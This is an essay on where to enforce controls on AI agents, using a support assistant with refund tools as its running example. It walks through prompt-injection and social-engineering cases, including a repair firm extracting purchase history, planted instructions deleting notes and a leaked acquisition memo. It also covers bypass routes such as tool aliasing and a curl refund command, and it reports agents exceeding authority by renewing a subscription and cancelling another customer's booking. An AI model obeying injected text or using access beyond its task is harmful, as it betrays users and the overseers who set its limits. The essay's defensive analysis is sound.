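The support assistant mostly avoids this problem at present, since it can send emails only to the address on the customer's account. But suppose the company wants it to arrange repairs, and adds a rule that allows emails to three approved repair firms. An employee at one of these firms would like to know what else the customers buy. He replies to a repair request, the company's system adds his reply to the ticket, and the reply asks for the customer's complete purchase history "for warranty purposes". The assistant then makes three calls:

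1. `read_ticket` returns the repairer's message. The policy allows this because the ticket is open.
2. `search_orders` returns six years of purchases. The policy allows this because they belong to the customer on the ticket.
3. `send_email` sends the list to the repair firm. The policy allows this because the firm is approved.

The engine has applied every rule correctly, and the log contains three unremarkable entries. The harm comes from data moving between the second call and the third, which no rule about a single call covers. In the function $D(t, a, s, p)$ from Jin and colleagues, a decision about the email can depend on the search only if the state $s$ records the search.

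Microsoft suggests some partial remedies. A pattern-matching rule could block emails that contain phone or card numbers, but it would miss a sentence such as "she bought a baby-food blender in March". A limit on the number of tool calls wouldn't help, because a legitimate repair request needs the same three calls.

AgentGuard's rules can refer to session history, so the company could deny any email to an outside firm after `search_orders` has run. But the assistant has to look up an order to find out which grinder is broken, so this rule would also block almost every legitimate repair request. Having an employee approve each such email would work, but it would take up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

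A more precise approach is information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and checks them before the data leaves. Under the policy Microsoft describes, data may go only to destinations compatible with its confidentiality label. If the results of `search_orders` carried a label that excludes repair firms, the check would stop the email. But once the model has read the purchase history, anything it writes could contain part of it. A cautious system would have to label the whole email as confidential, even if it said only that the grinder's motor had failed. Somebody would still have to decide when to let such an email through.

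The Agent Control Specification defines eight points in an agent's run at which a host can apply a policy, including before and after each tool call, and it supports security labels for tools. Each check is evaluated separately, so if a rule depends on earlier calls or on the sensitivity of data the agent has already read, the host has to record that information and pass it in. If the host doesn't record the search, the decision about the email will be the same as before. Microsoft plans to make the specification the policy language of the toolkit's next version, and the host would still have to keep the history. Policies that evaluate whole sequences were still on Microsoft's roadmap in its April post.

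For repairs, the company could more simply give the assistant a `request_repair` tool that accepts only an order number and a choice from a list of faults, and have its own code write the email from a template. The assistant then can't add six years of purchases to the email. The policy file can forbid general emails to repair firms, but only the host's developers can design the narrower tool.

### What a denial guarantees

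According to Cloud Wars, Microsoft says the toolkit makes agents "incapable of misbehaving", rather than just asking them to follow rules, because they can't take an action the toolkit denies. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes it as the first toolkit to address all ten of OWASP's agent risks, but also says that no security layer is a silver bullet. The repair example refutes the claim that agents can't misbehave, since the assistant misbehaved without attempting a forbidden call. The narrower claim, that a denied action can't happen, holds only under certain conditions.

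If a developer installs Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit but forgets to load the policy files, it allows every action, and the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". An error during policy evaluation, however, blocks the call. Allowing everything when no policy is loaded is a strange default for a product whose launch post recommends making security the default. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* advises developers to use a strict mode that denies anything the rules don't allow, and to run the toolkit's diagnostic commands to confirm that enforcement works.

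The rules also have to catch an action registered under another name. Suppose the company blocks `issue_refund` by name during a fraud investigation, but another team has registered the same function as `refund_v2`. Microsoft calls this tool aliasing. A policy that allows only listed tools would block the unlisted `refund_v2`, but a policy that allows everything except a list of forbidden tools would let the refund through.

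Finally, the action has to pass through the engine. Microsoft's specification for the engine, *Agent OS Policy Engine*, calls it the single enforcement point for "all governed agent actions", which excludes any route that the developers didn't connect. Microsoft describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware that doesn't provide operating-system or hardware isolation. In a single-process deployment, other code could therefore call the refund function directly. Developers can instead run the engine in a separate container beside the agent, as mosiddi explains, but that protects the refund only if the agent has no other way to reach the ledger.

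The toolkit leaves gaps that different parties are best placed to cover:

| Gap | Example in the support assistant | Who has to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| No policy loaded | Every refund runs | Host developer, by testing at startup that a forbidden call fails |
| No proof in the basic check that the model made the call | Someone inserts a $40 refund into a saved conversation | Library maker, by checking calls against real model turns |
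| Allowed calls combine into harm | Purchase history goes to a repair firm | Host developer, by narrowing the tools or tracking the data |
| Hidden instructions influence the model | An email to the customer contains a false warranty promise | Model vendor in part; host developer, by checking or templating the text |
| The log doesn't confirm the result | The bank rejects a refund marked as executed | Owner of the refund service, by reconciling the records |
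| Credentials outlast a task | A token for sending email stays valid during an unrelated search | Whoever issues the credentials, by making them short-lived |
| Other code bypasses the engine | A compromised package calls the refund function | Infrastructure team and owner of the ledger, by enforcing limits outside the process |

The gap involving hidden instructions is the hardest to assign. Microsoft says the toolkit doesn't detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, although its introductory post says that response inspection catches poisoned outputs "at the boundary". Both statements can be true if the sanitiser recognises familiar attacks and misses new ones. Microsoft recommends adding a model-level filter such as its Azure AI Content Safety service, but such a filter would have trouble catching an email that promises a five-year warranty on a grinder with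 a two-year warranty, because the email contains nothing toxic or suspicious and is addressed to the right customer. The company would need to check the promise against its own warranty terms before sending the email.

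## The view that the boundary must lie outside the agent's process

A policy engine inside the support assistant's process can deny a $4,000 refund, but it can't stop another package in that process from calling the refund function directly. People who want the boundary outside the process would put the important checks where the agent can't change or avoid them, such as in the operating system, the network or the payment service. They can accept permission rules in a library as a convenience but object to relying on them, because a check that shares memory, identity and privileges with the agent is likely to fail when the agent does.

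Packages in a Node.js or Python application share memory, so a compromised date-formatting package could replace `checkPrice` with a function that allows everything. They also share an identity, so the payment service receives the same API key whether a refund passed the check or bypassed it. Shared privileges matter most if the assistant has a shell, because a shell command runs under the application's account and can probably edit the settings file that holds the deny rules.

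Moving the check to a second process only partly separates it from the agent, because two processes under one account have separate memory but can still change the same files. To count as outside the agent, the check must run under an account or on a machine that the agent cannot control.

### The reference monitor

The usual standard for such a check comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study addressed the threat of legitimate users writing programs to take over the system. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test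 completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory. But to read or write a file, a program had to call the supervisor, the privileged part of the system, which mostly ran with that confinement switched off, so the hardware check was not always invoked. Counting the supervisor as part of the mechanism didn't help, because the supervisor and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Testers had also broken into the system several times, so it wasn't tamper-proof.

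An in-process control layer for the support assistant does about as badly:

| Requirement | How the layer does |
|---|---|
| Always invoked | It checks calls that the library dispatches, but other code in the process can call `issue_refund` or the payment service directly |
| Tamper-proof | Any package in the process could change its code or rules in memory |
| Small enough to verify | The rules may fit on a page, but enforcing them depends on the library, the application and every package loaded with them |

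Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has the same limits when it runs in the agent's process.

How much this matters depends on the attacker. A customer can put instructions in a ticket but can't run code inside the process, provided the four tools do only what they should. Anderson similarly accepted that a computer of the time could run a secure database query system if the application checked every reference to the data and its users could only query. The main remaining risk was a "trap door" hidden in the application or the software beneath it. For the support assistant, the equivalent is a malicious package. An in-process check could therefore be reasonable protection against hostile tickets but poor protection for an agent with a shell.

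### The confused deputy

Even when every check works as written, the assistant can also do damage by using its own legitimate access for the wrong person. This makes it a confused deputy. Hardy explained the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX and let it write to files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote it.

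Having the compiler check file names wouldn't have been a good fix. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, some might legitimately write to SYSX, and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive file there. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare granted the extra permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a file.

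Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two sources of authority to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, the kind of reference that Hydra used, which both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

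Suppose the support assistant connects to the order database through `support-app`, a service account that can read every customer's orders. A customer wants to find out where his former business partner has moved. He opens a ticket about "my order", gives the partner's order number and asks the assistant to confirm the delivery address. `search_orders` looks up the number, the database allows the query because `support-app` may read any order, and the assistant emails him the partner's address.

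A library rule that compares the order's owner with the customer on the ticket would have to be repeated for every tool that uses `support-app`, and a developer who adds an invoice tool next year may not know that. With a credential limited to this customer's orders, the database would return nothing for the partner's order, whichever tool made the request. Hardy's point about timing applies here too. If an administrator gives the account more access for a new sales report, `search_orders` can become unsafe even if nobody changes its code.

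In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the NCSC post that called language models inherently confusable, David C advises developers to assume that an attacker could do anything possible with direct access to the model's tools, and to limit those actions with ordinary code. The post also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to the level of the person whose text it is processing.

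Under this rule, the assistant would lose `issue_refund` as soon as it opened a ticket, because customers can see their own orders but can't pay themselves refunds. It could still submit a refund request, as a customer can on a web form, and another system would decide whether to pay.

### Sandboxes, networks and credentials

In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI gives companies similar advice. It says authorisation and policy controls must remain effective when agents are "mistaken or misaligned" (a misaligned agent pursues goals its operators didn't intend). It adds that an agent harness, the software connecting a model to its tools, doesn't inherently provide isolation. This admission is useful because OpenAI publishes an agent library, but it also suits the company, since customers must then arrange isolation for any agents they run themselves.

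A sandbox limits what the agent can reach on its own machine. The company could run the assistant in a container, under a separate account, with no access to the web application's configuration files. If a hidden instruction led the assistant to search for the database password with a shell command, it would find nothing. The sandbox does little to control refunds and emails, because the assistant has to send those requests out of the container to do its job.

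A firewall or proxy outside the container can restrict where those requests go. The assistant needs to reach only the model's vendor, the order database, the payment service and the mail service, so the company can block everything else. A compromised package then couldn't upload customer records to its author's server, though it might still email them through the mail service. OpenAI describes a related case in which an agent reads customer records and drafts messages. Requiring approval before a message goes out limits what the agent can send that way, but the agent has still read the records, and any other permitted routes stay open.

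Credentials can narrow the access that remains. OpenAI advises against giving agents long-lived or shared API keys and passwords, and recommends short-lived credentials that work only for a particular task and resource. For the support assistant, that could work as follows:

1. A customer logs in and opens a ticket. The company's login service issues a signed task token that names the customer, the assistant and the ticket.
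2. When the assistant needs to look up an order, the host's code sends the task token to a credential broker, a separate service that issues credentials.
3. The broker returns a token that only the order database accepts. It permits reading this customer's orders and expires after five minutes.
4. The host's code attaches the token to the query, and the model never receives it.
5. The database service verifies the token and returns only that customer's orders.

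The broker has to require the signed task token, because if it accepted a customer number alone, a compromised package could request access to anyone's orders. Even with the signature, a compromised process could misuse the tokens of every customer it was serving at that moment, but this is still much better than exposing the whole customer base.

Short token lifetimes complicate the pauses described earlier. If an employee approves Friday's refund on Monday, the token from Friday has expired, and the host has to obtain a new one after the customer has probably logged out. OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent doesn't necessarily invalidate tokens it has already received, so the company needs to revoke the agent's access separately.

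The timing of the check also matters. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns against evaluating permissions only when a system starts. In its example, which resembles the kitchen company's assistant, an organisation deploys an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up accounts, then adds a third-party scheduling component with broad access. An attacker compromises that component, and the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions for account changes that should need a fresh check. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach the ones that handle billing and refunds.

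This scenario supports both separate environments and a check on every request, but a library could also run that check, so the scenario doesn't settle where it should run. In another scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems. An attacker compromises one of its minor tools and uses that access to approve payments. The logs look normal because every request carries the trusted agent's identity. A separate token for each task would give investigators more evidence. The agencies are more cautious than OpenAI about which work to give agents. They recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would probably exclude a $4,000 refund.

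### Other routes to the same money

A second name for the same function, such as `refund_v2`, is only one way round a deny rule for `issue_refund`. Suppose the assistant also has a shell for converting customers' photographs, and an environment variable contains the payment service's API key. The model can then use the shell to send the refund request itself:

```
curl https://payments.internal/refunds \
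  -H "Authorization: Bearer $PAYMENTS_KEY" \
  -d '{"order_id": "48213", "amount": 149}'
```

The deny rule works as written, because nobody called `issue_refund`. A tool that makes general web requests would provide another route, as would a payment provider's MCP server that offers `create_credit_note`, if the company's accounts system pays credit notes automatically. The developer could block all of these by name, but would first have to find every tool that could be used to pay out money, and repeat the search whenever someone adds a tool. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls, and recommends testing tools in combination as well as separately.

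If the assistant's right to create refunds is removed in the payment service, the service will reject any refund request made with the assistant's credential, whether it comes from `issue_refund`, the shell or a tool that someone installs later.

A check at the resource protects against indirect routes only if the agent can't alter the data the check relies on. If the assistant gained an `edit_order` tool for correcting mistakes, it could change the recorded price of a $15 whisk to $99 and then request a $99 refund. A payment service that compares the refund with the order database would approve it. The payment service should instead compare the refund with its own record of what the customer's card was charged, which the assistant can't edit.

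### Moving the refund limit to the payment service

OpenAI advises companies to "place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit", and its examples include payment thresholds. For the kitchen company, the closest practical place is the payment service, which writes to the ledger and instructs the bank. A constructed version of its refund function, in simplified code, might be:

```
refund(token, request_id, order_id, amount):
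  claims = verify(token, audience="payments")
  begin transaction
    payment = lock_payment(order_id)
    require payment.customer == claims.customer
    if already_processed(request_id):
      return earlier_result(request_id)
    require 0 < amount <= payment.charged - payment.refunded
    if payment.refunded + amount >= 100:
      require staff_approval(request_id, order_id, amount)
    write_refund(request_id, order_id, amount)
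  commit
```

Employees approve refunds on a page with their own login, and the page records the approval in the payment service. The assistant's token can't create approvals. The payment service must also be the only program with write access to the ledger, because otherwise the assistant could bypass the service.

The threshold applies to the total refunded on an order. The earlier configurations compared each refund with $100 on its own, so an assistant could have refunded the $4,000 oven in 40 payments of $99 and one of $40 without triggering a review. Locking the payment record prevents simultaneous runs of the assistant from refunding the same item twice. Without the lock, two runs refunding the same $60 mixer could both read a balance of $60 before either has paid, and a price check in each run would allow both refunds. With it, the payment service makes the second request wait until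 the first is done, by which time nothing is left to refund.

| Event | Checks only in the agent's process | Checks in the payment service too |
|---|---|---|
| `checkPrice` crashes while the refund tool is on the allow list | The $4,000 refund runs | It fails until an employee approves it |
| A compromised package requests the $4,000 itself | The refund runs | It fails until an employee approves it |
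| Two runs refund a $60 mixer at once | The company may pay $120 | The company pays $60 |
| The assistant splits the $4,000 into 41 refunds | All 41 run | One refund of $99 runs, and the others need approval |
| A customer falsely claims that a $40 scale is broken | The $40 refund runs | The $40 refund runs |

This comes considerably closer to meeting Anderson's requirements. Every refund must pass through the function, which the agent can't alter. An auditor can read the function in a few minutes, although its guarantee also depends on the database, the login service and the rest of the payment service. The library's checks are still useful for rejecting a bad request early and giving the model the reason, but the limit no longer depends on them.

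A recent incident in Australia may show what happens without such limits. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant changed a gym-booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user hadn't explicitly approved and it couldn't reverse. If the booking system enforced its limits only in its user interface, a program could have bypassed them by sending requests directly to the server. A server that let customers change only their own bookings would have protected the other customer, whatever the assistant was trying to do.

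### Faults in OpenClaw's own checks

The case for an outside boundary is stronger if faults in agent runtimes are common. Zhang and colleagues, who contrasted libraries with installable agents, collected all 602 security advisories that the OpenClaw project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, almost six a day. They excluded 130 because they couldn't recover the code change that fixed the flaw, and 26 because the affected code contained no JavaScript or TypeScript. Of the remaining 446, 12 were critical and 134 were high in severity.

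The largest group, with 77 advisories, concerned authorisation bypass, in which software lets someone do something they have no right to do. Path traversal, where a crafted file path leads outside the permitted directory, accounted for 31, and command injection for 30. Another 16 involved incomplete deny lists, which are hard to find in an audit because the code looks correct and only someone who knows what the list should contain can notice a missing entry.

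Zhang and colleagues then tested whether automated tools could find such flaws. They used Semgrep, which searches source code for patterns, and CodeQL, which runs queries on a model of the program's structure. They wrote additional rules for both, named the collection ClawAudit and divided it into five categories. The numbers below count detection rules, not advisories:

| Category | Example of a fault | Semgrep rules | CodeQL queries |
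|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | A folder's name adds instructions to the system prompt | 3 | 4 |
| Tool and skill execution | Text from the model becomes part of a shell command | 5 | 3 |
| Permission and isolation | A file operation reaches outside its directory | 14 | 12 |
| Network and communication | A password ends up in a log | 13 | 7 |
| Authentication and authorisation | A check allows callers by default | 9 | 4 |

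Three more Semgrep rules cover flaws in web pages. Zhang and colleagues wrote all the rules using the 229 advisories published before 1 April, then tested them once on the 217 published later. Semgrep detected 47 of the 217 (21.7%) with its standard rules, and ClawAudit's rules raised that to 145 (66.8%). CodeQL's detections rose from 30 (13.8%) to 163 (75.1%). These rates were all within four percentage points of those on the earlier advisories, which suggests that the rules weren't simply fitted to known flaws.

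The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. In the test, a tool counted as finding a flaw if it flagged anything in a file that the later fix changed, even an unrelated line. Broad rules flag more lines, so they score more accidental hits, and the test included no sound code for comparison. When Zhang and colleagues scanned OpenClaw's current code with ClawAudit's rules, Semgrep produced 3,473 findings and CodeQL produced 3,756. One reviewer inspected 25 from each and judged three in each sample to be real, a precision of 12%. The rules that produced the most findings had no correct ones in the sample, so precision across the whole list might be even lower.

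The advisories are better evidence than the detection rates. They show that the code meant to check an agent's actions often had faults, and nothing inside OpenClaw's runtime would contain those faults. Some could do harm without any mistake by the model. For example, an error message that included a Telegram address could leak information even if the model refused every dangerous request.

The scan also illustrates Anderson's requirement of smallness. OpenClaw had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files, and 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard security queries each failed to finish within four hours. Much of that code has nothing to do with permissions, but without an internal boundary, a fault anywhere in the runtime could still affect them. Fixing hundreds of flaws doesn't show that few remain. Anderson likewise argued that if a team hired to break into a computer failed, nobody would yet know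 whether the system was secure.

OpenClaw is imperfect evidence about agent libraries. It comes with a shell, a browser, messaging connections and a system for loading other people's skills, all of which need code that a small library may not have. A host that imports a library for four refund-related tools can leave most of this out and run the rest with few privileges. The number of advisories also depends on how many people looked for flaws and how readily the project published them. Zhang and colleagues tested no other agent, and they expect their categories to apply to local agents with a similar structure, but not every library fits that description. The flaw in how Google's ADK verified confirmations shows that a library can have the same kind of fault, but one example doesn't show how common such faults are.

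### What the payment service can't judge

The customer with the supposedly broken scale gets $40 under both designs. The payment service has records showing that he bought the scale and hasn't had a refund, but it can't check whether the scale works. It also can't distinguish a refund he requested from one the assistant issued after misreading a question about the returns policy. Only the host has the conversation that would show the mistake.

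OpenAI's guide gives an example of this problem. An agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The payment system's limits may allow both the vendor and the amount, but the renewal commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for new commitments. The payment system could enforce part of this by requiring an approved purchase order for every payment, but a person still has to decide which purchases to approve.

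Limits outside the agent's process can also be too strict. If the company wants to give an unhappy customer $20 more than she paid, the payment service's cap will block it. An employee then needs a separate way to issue the credit, and the company has to prevent the assistant from using it. A sandbox or firewall is even less precise, because if it allows the assistant to connect to the mail service, the assistant can send a stolen customer list as easily as an apology.

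The host organisation also has to configure these controls, so moving them out of the process doesn't remove the risk of a careless setting. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, for example by letting a calendar bot read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. OpenAI makes customers responsible for constraining and validating the access they grant, even when a provider runs the agent. A developer who forgets to require approval for refunds could just as easily give the assistant an administrator's key, and the payment service would then accept any request that key allows.

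In a large company, different teams often run the payment service and build the assistant, so a limit set by one team may stop a mistake made by the other. The payments team can also set one cap for the assistant, the website and the telephone staff. The kitchen-equipment company might have one developer for all of this, and it probably rents its payment service. If the provider's API key allows any refund on any order, the developer has to build a small service that holds the key and enforces the limits, and run it under an account that the assistant can't use.

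## Whether host developers do the work left to them

The view that libraries should supply controls and leave policy to hosts depends on whether host developers actually set those controls up.

To measure whether host developers do this work, researchers have mainly read the source code of published agent software. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) classified 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced what happens by default to an ordinary MCP tool call in 25 popular open-source applications and 16 agent libraries. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for ten security mechanisms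 in each of 40 coding agents.

| Researchers | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majeed and colleagues | Applications with code that makes a tool call wait for approval | 638 of 1,714 (37.2%) |
| Majeed and colleagues | Applications with a user-controlled list or switch for servers or tools | 1,325 of 1,717 (77.2%) |
| Majeed and colleagues | Applications with neither | 20.0% of 1,703 |
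| Yao and colleagues | Applications with no approval step by default | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| Yao and colleagues | Agent libraries with no approval step by default | 16 of 16 |
| Dai and colleagues | Command-running projects with approval or authorisation controls | 137 of 148 (92.6%) |
| Dai and colleagues | Command-running projects with a sandbox or similar isolation | 103 of 148 (69.6%) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Security mechanisms confirmed in coding agents | 205 of 400, with 83 absent and 112 unresolved |

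### What the counts measure

The 37.2% and 92.6% figures are compatible because they measure different things. Dai and colleagues count any control that requires an explicit grant, such as a token that an application requires from programs calling its interface. The token blocks programs that don't have it, but a $4,000 refund requested by a logged-in customer would still go through without anyone reviewing it.

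The 37.2% figure is more relevant to the support assistant, though it probably overstates how many applications ask before running a tool. Majeed and colleagues had a language model label the code, and counted an approval step wherever the code clearly contained one. They checked 30 applications by hand and found 96.5% of the labels correct. One of their examples is the desktop assistant 5ire, which lets the user allow a tool always, never or once. Yao and colleagues, however, list 5ire among the applications with no approval step by default. The two groups may have read different versions, but more likely 5ire has the step and it is off until the user turns it on.

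The 77.2% for lists and switches is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a switch for a whole server is enough to count. An application could qualify even if connecting the courier's server exposed all twelve of its tools to the model. The table also doesn't show whether hosts check arguments against their own records, such as a refund against the price paid. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because supporters of leaving policy to the host say that only the host can make these checks.

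Twelve of the 16 libraries offer either an approval option or a hook that runs before a tool call. The other four offer neither, according to Yao and colleagues, so host developers who use one of them have to build the control as well as set the policy.

Unlike the support assistant, most of the applications in these studies let users connect whatever servers they like. They are chat programs, coding tools and similar products, and their developers can't know whether a user will add a weather service or a payment service. A developer who leaves approval off by default passes the decision to the user, much as the library's maker passed it to the developer. Companies rarely publish the code of their internal applications, so these figures can't show how many businesses with a fixed set of tools have configured them properly.

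### Servers and hosts that rely on each other

An application without an approval step does little harm if it only searches the web. Yao and colleagues therefore looked at destructive tools, which can irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They paired 269 such tools from the official MCP registry with each of the 25 applications, and weighted the results to account for how they sampled the tools. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call would run by default without enforced approval.

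The server that provides a tool could make up for a careless host by asking the user for confirmation itself. MCP supports this through elicitation, in which the server sends a question and the host displays it. But an estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Some server developers leave it out because they expect the host to ask. The maintainers of a server for the mapping program QGIS turned off its confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", although many clients don't.

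Even tools that ask the user before a destructive action can often run without the user's approval if the host can't display the question. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that use elicitation by default before such an action. When the host can't display the question, 38 refuse to run, 30 proceed, and 100 accept a flag such as `confirm=true`, which the model can set. One server in the registry asks before it deletes an entire database, but deletes it without asking if the host doesn't support elicitation. Two popular applications, Cline and LibreChat, don't support elicitation and don't prompt by default, so a user who connected that server to either one with default settings would not be asked before the deletion.

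Yao and colleagues built a small server that stores notes and connected it to agents made with four libraries, all with default approval settings. The user asked the agent to delete one note, but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another. Across five inexpensive models, the agents deleted the second note in 479 of 1,200 runs. One model never did it, while another did it in 215 of 240 runs. Each library accounted for between 105 and 126 of the 479 deletions, so the choice of library made little difference. When the server required a confirmation flag, the models usually set it themselves. With approval off, the user's only protection was the model's judgement, though a stronger model might have resisted more often.

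Makers of commercial products seem to do better. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, the share of pairs without approval fell from 60.7% to 47.5%, the drop one would expect if the seven contributed almost no unapproved pairs. However, Yao and colleagues relied on the vendors' documentation for these products, and measured only the defaults, which users can change.

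They also estimated that the unapproved share would fall to 5.4% if every host asked before running any tool that its server hadn't marked as read-only or non-destructive. If every host only displayed the questions that servers send, the share would still be 56.7%, because so few servers send any. Host developers could therefore close most of the gap without help from server authors, though users would also see many more prompts for harmless tools.

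### Controls that get in the way of work

Many of the missing controls exist but are switched off. Zhu and colleagues found that about half of the mechanisms they confirmed in coding agents were opt-in. They also ran 2,500 trials with six of the agents, all using the same model, to test what some of the mechanisms do. Each trial combined a legitimate programming task with misleading or malicious material in the agent's environment.

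| Setting turned on | Successful attacks | Effect on legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | Rose from 29.2% to 95.6% | Agents completed more |
| Network isolation | Fell from 57.1% to 0.8% | Completion fell by 24.5 percentage points |
| Read-only mode | Fell from 8.3% to 0.8% | Completion fell by 34.0 percentage points |

The starting rates differ, so the rows show the effect of each setting but can't be used to rank the settings. They suggest why a developer under pressure might choose the dangerous option. Automatic approval makes the agent more useful straight away, while the harm appears only if someone attacks. However, blocking a list of dangerous commands reduced the effects of attacks and also slightly increased the number of tasks that agents completed.

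These trials show what a setting does once someone has chosen it, not how many people choose it. The results also may not apply to coding agents, which need much broader powers than an assistant with four tools. Read-only mode would make the support assistant useless for refunds, but a company that only wanted help looking up orders could use something similar without losing much.

### Rules that only the model reads

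Some developers think carefully about what an agent may do but write the limits as instructions to the model, which don't block anything. Claude Code, for example, reads a file called `CLAUDE.md`, in which developers write such instructions in ordinary English.

*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) used a language model to find security rules in 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files and compare those rules with Claude Code's built-in controls. The model classified 870 of 4,661 candidate passages as security rules. Only about 4% to 16% of these rules had a built-in control that could enforce them without extra code, depending on how closely the control had to match. Two security practitioners checked a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's output.

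The unmatched rules are often reasonable. A permission rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but it can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the built-in controls match commands and file paths and can't check whether a change contains a password. They can't enforce the kitchen company's cap on refunds either, because that takes code that looks up the order.

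Yan points out that the developer gets no feedback on whether a security rule is enforced. Code with an error fails to run, but a security rule that nothing enforces looks the same in the file as one that a permission rule could enforce, so it is easy to believe the work is done.

The share of rules that went unenforced may not be 84% to 96%, because Yan excluded hooks, the usual way to enforce a complicated rule, and didn't check what each project had enabled. The files came from the top results of a GitHub search, not a random sample, and the extraction method caught only about two-thirds of the eligible rules. The most important finding for host developers is that ready-made settings cover few of the rules they want, so developers who are left to set policy usually have to do some programming too.

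### A missing check in Paperclip

Records of software vulnerabilities are weaker evidence about host developers than these counts are. The flaws in agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel, and the OpenClaw advisories behind ClawAudit, concern code that vendors or projects distribute to others. If the kitchen company lists its refund tool in the wrong place, one of its developers corrects the line, and the mistake usually doesn't appear in a public database.

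Paperclip is an exception because it is itself a host application. It manages a company's AI agents, including their credentials and their access to the machine they run on. SC Media reports that researchers at the security company Oasis found a flaw in Paperclip's authorisation checks, CVE-2026-41679, with the maximum severity score of 10.0. An attacker could use it to raise an account's privileges, import a malicious agent configuration and run commands on the server. Sagi Layani, who led the research, said an attacker could take over any affected installation they could reach.

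Paperclip is designed to let agents run system commands with the full privileges of the operating system. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, another security company, told SC Media that the authorisation checks were therefore the only thing protecting the server from outsiders. Paperclip's developers had to write those checks. A company that installed the product presumably couldn't add the missing check in its settings, although it could have kept the server off the public internet or run it on a machine that held nothing valuable.

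A second flaw was that Paperclip's local development mode treated every request to the computer's own internal address as coming from an administrator. Its developers had apparently considered who should have access, but they wrongly assumed that only trusted programs on the same machine could reach that address. A malicious web page could also reach it through a browser on that machine.

The people SC Media quotes divide the blame slightly differently. Eli Ainhorn of Noma Labs blames the makers of agent tools in general, for dangerous default permissions and for treating untrusted input as safe instructions. Calderone also blames the design, but he tells teams that run Paperclip locally to make sure that this mode requires a login. Everyone the article quotes works in security, and none of them is from Paperclip. The article reports flaws that researchers found, but no real attacks that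 used them.

### Test attacks on Letta Code and Clawith

The malicious product review came from GreyZone, a benchmark that uses complete applications with their own interfaces and permissions. Zhou and colleagues prepared 46 attack scenarios for ten open-source applications, including a trading agent, a banking assistant and a home-automation system. A separate program checks each application's records to decide whether an attack worked, so an agent's claim to have leaked a secret doesn't count. Zhou and colleagues report no success rates but describe two attacks in detail, each from a single run with one automated attack tool.

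In the first attack, a coding agent called Letta Code answered requests from people working on a private software project. It had access to an API key but was instructed not to reveal credentials. The attack tool posed as a colleague with a login problem and sent ten messages asking for the key in various forms. Letta Code refused each time, and the key never appeared in its replies. It agreed to run some harmless login tests, and the attack tool used an error message from one of them as a new excuse to ask for the key.

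The key stayed secret because the model refused to post it. Zhou and colleagues had given the agent access to the key, and they mention no check that would have stopped it from posting the key if the ninth excuse had been more convincing. A host that kept the key in a separate service wouldn't have had to rely on the model's refusal.

The second attack succeeded. Clawith is a platform where a company's employees work with several agents. An agent in a shared group chat could message a private agent that held a confidential memo about a planned acquisition. Ordinary employees couldn't contact the private agent, and the memo was marked for management only.

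The attacker, posing as an ordinary employee, asked the group's agent for figures from the memo, and the agent refused. In the fourth message, the attacker claimed that the project lead had given permission and supplied a quotation saying so. The agent accepted this without checking. After one more message, it fetched the bid ceiling, the deadline and a contact's name from the private agent and posted them to the group.

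Clawith's restriction on direct contact worked as designed, but the group's agent had more access than the people who could give it instructions. It asked the private agent for the information without mentioning who wanted it, so the private agent couldn't refuse based on who was asking. Zhou and colleagues attribute the leak to the group's agent accepting the attacker's claim to be authorised and not passing on the doubt about that claim. A host developer could have prevented the leak by requiring the project lead to approve the request from their own account, or by removing the connection between the two agents.

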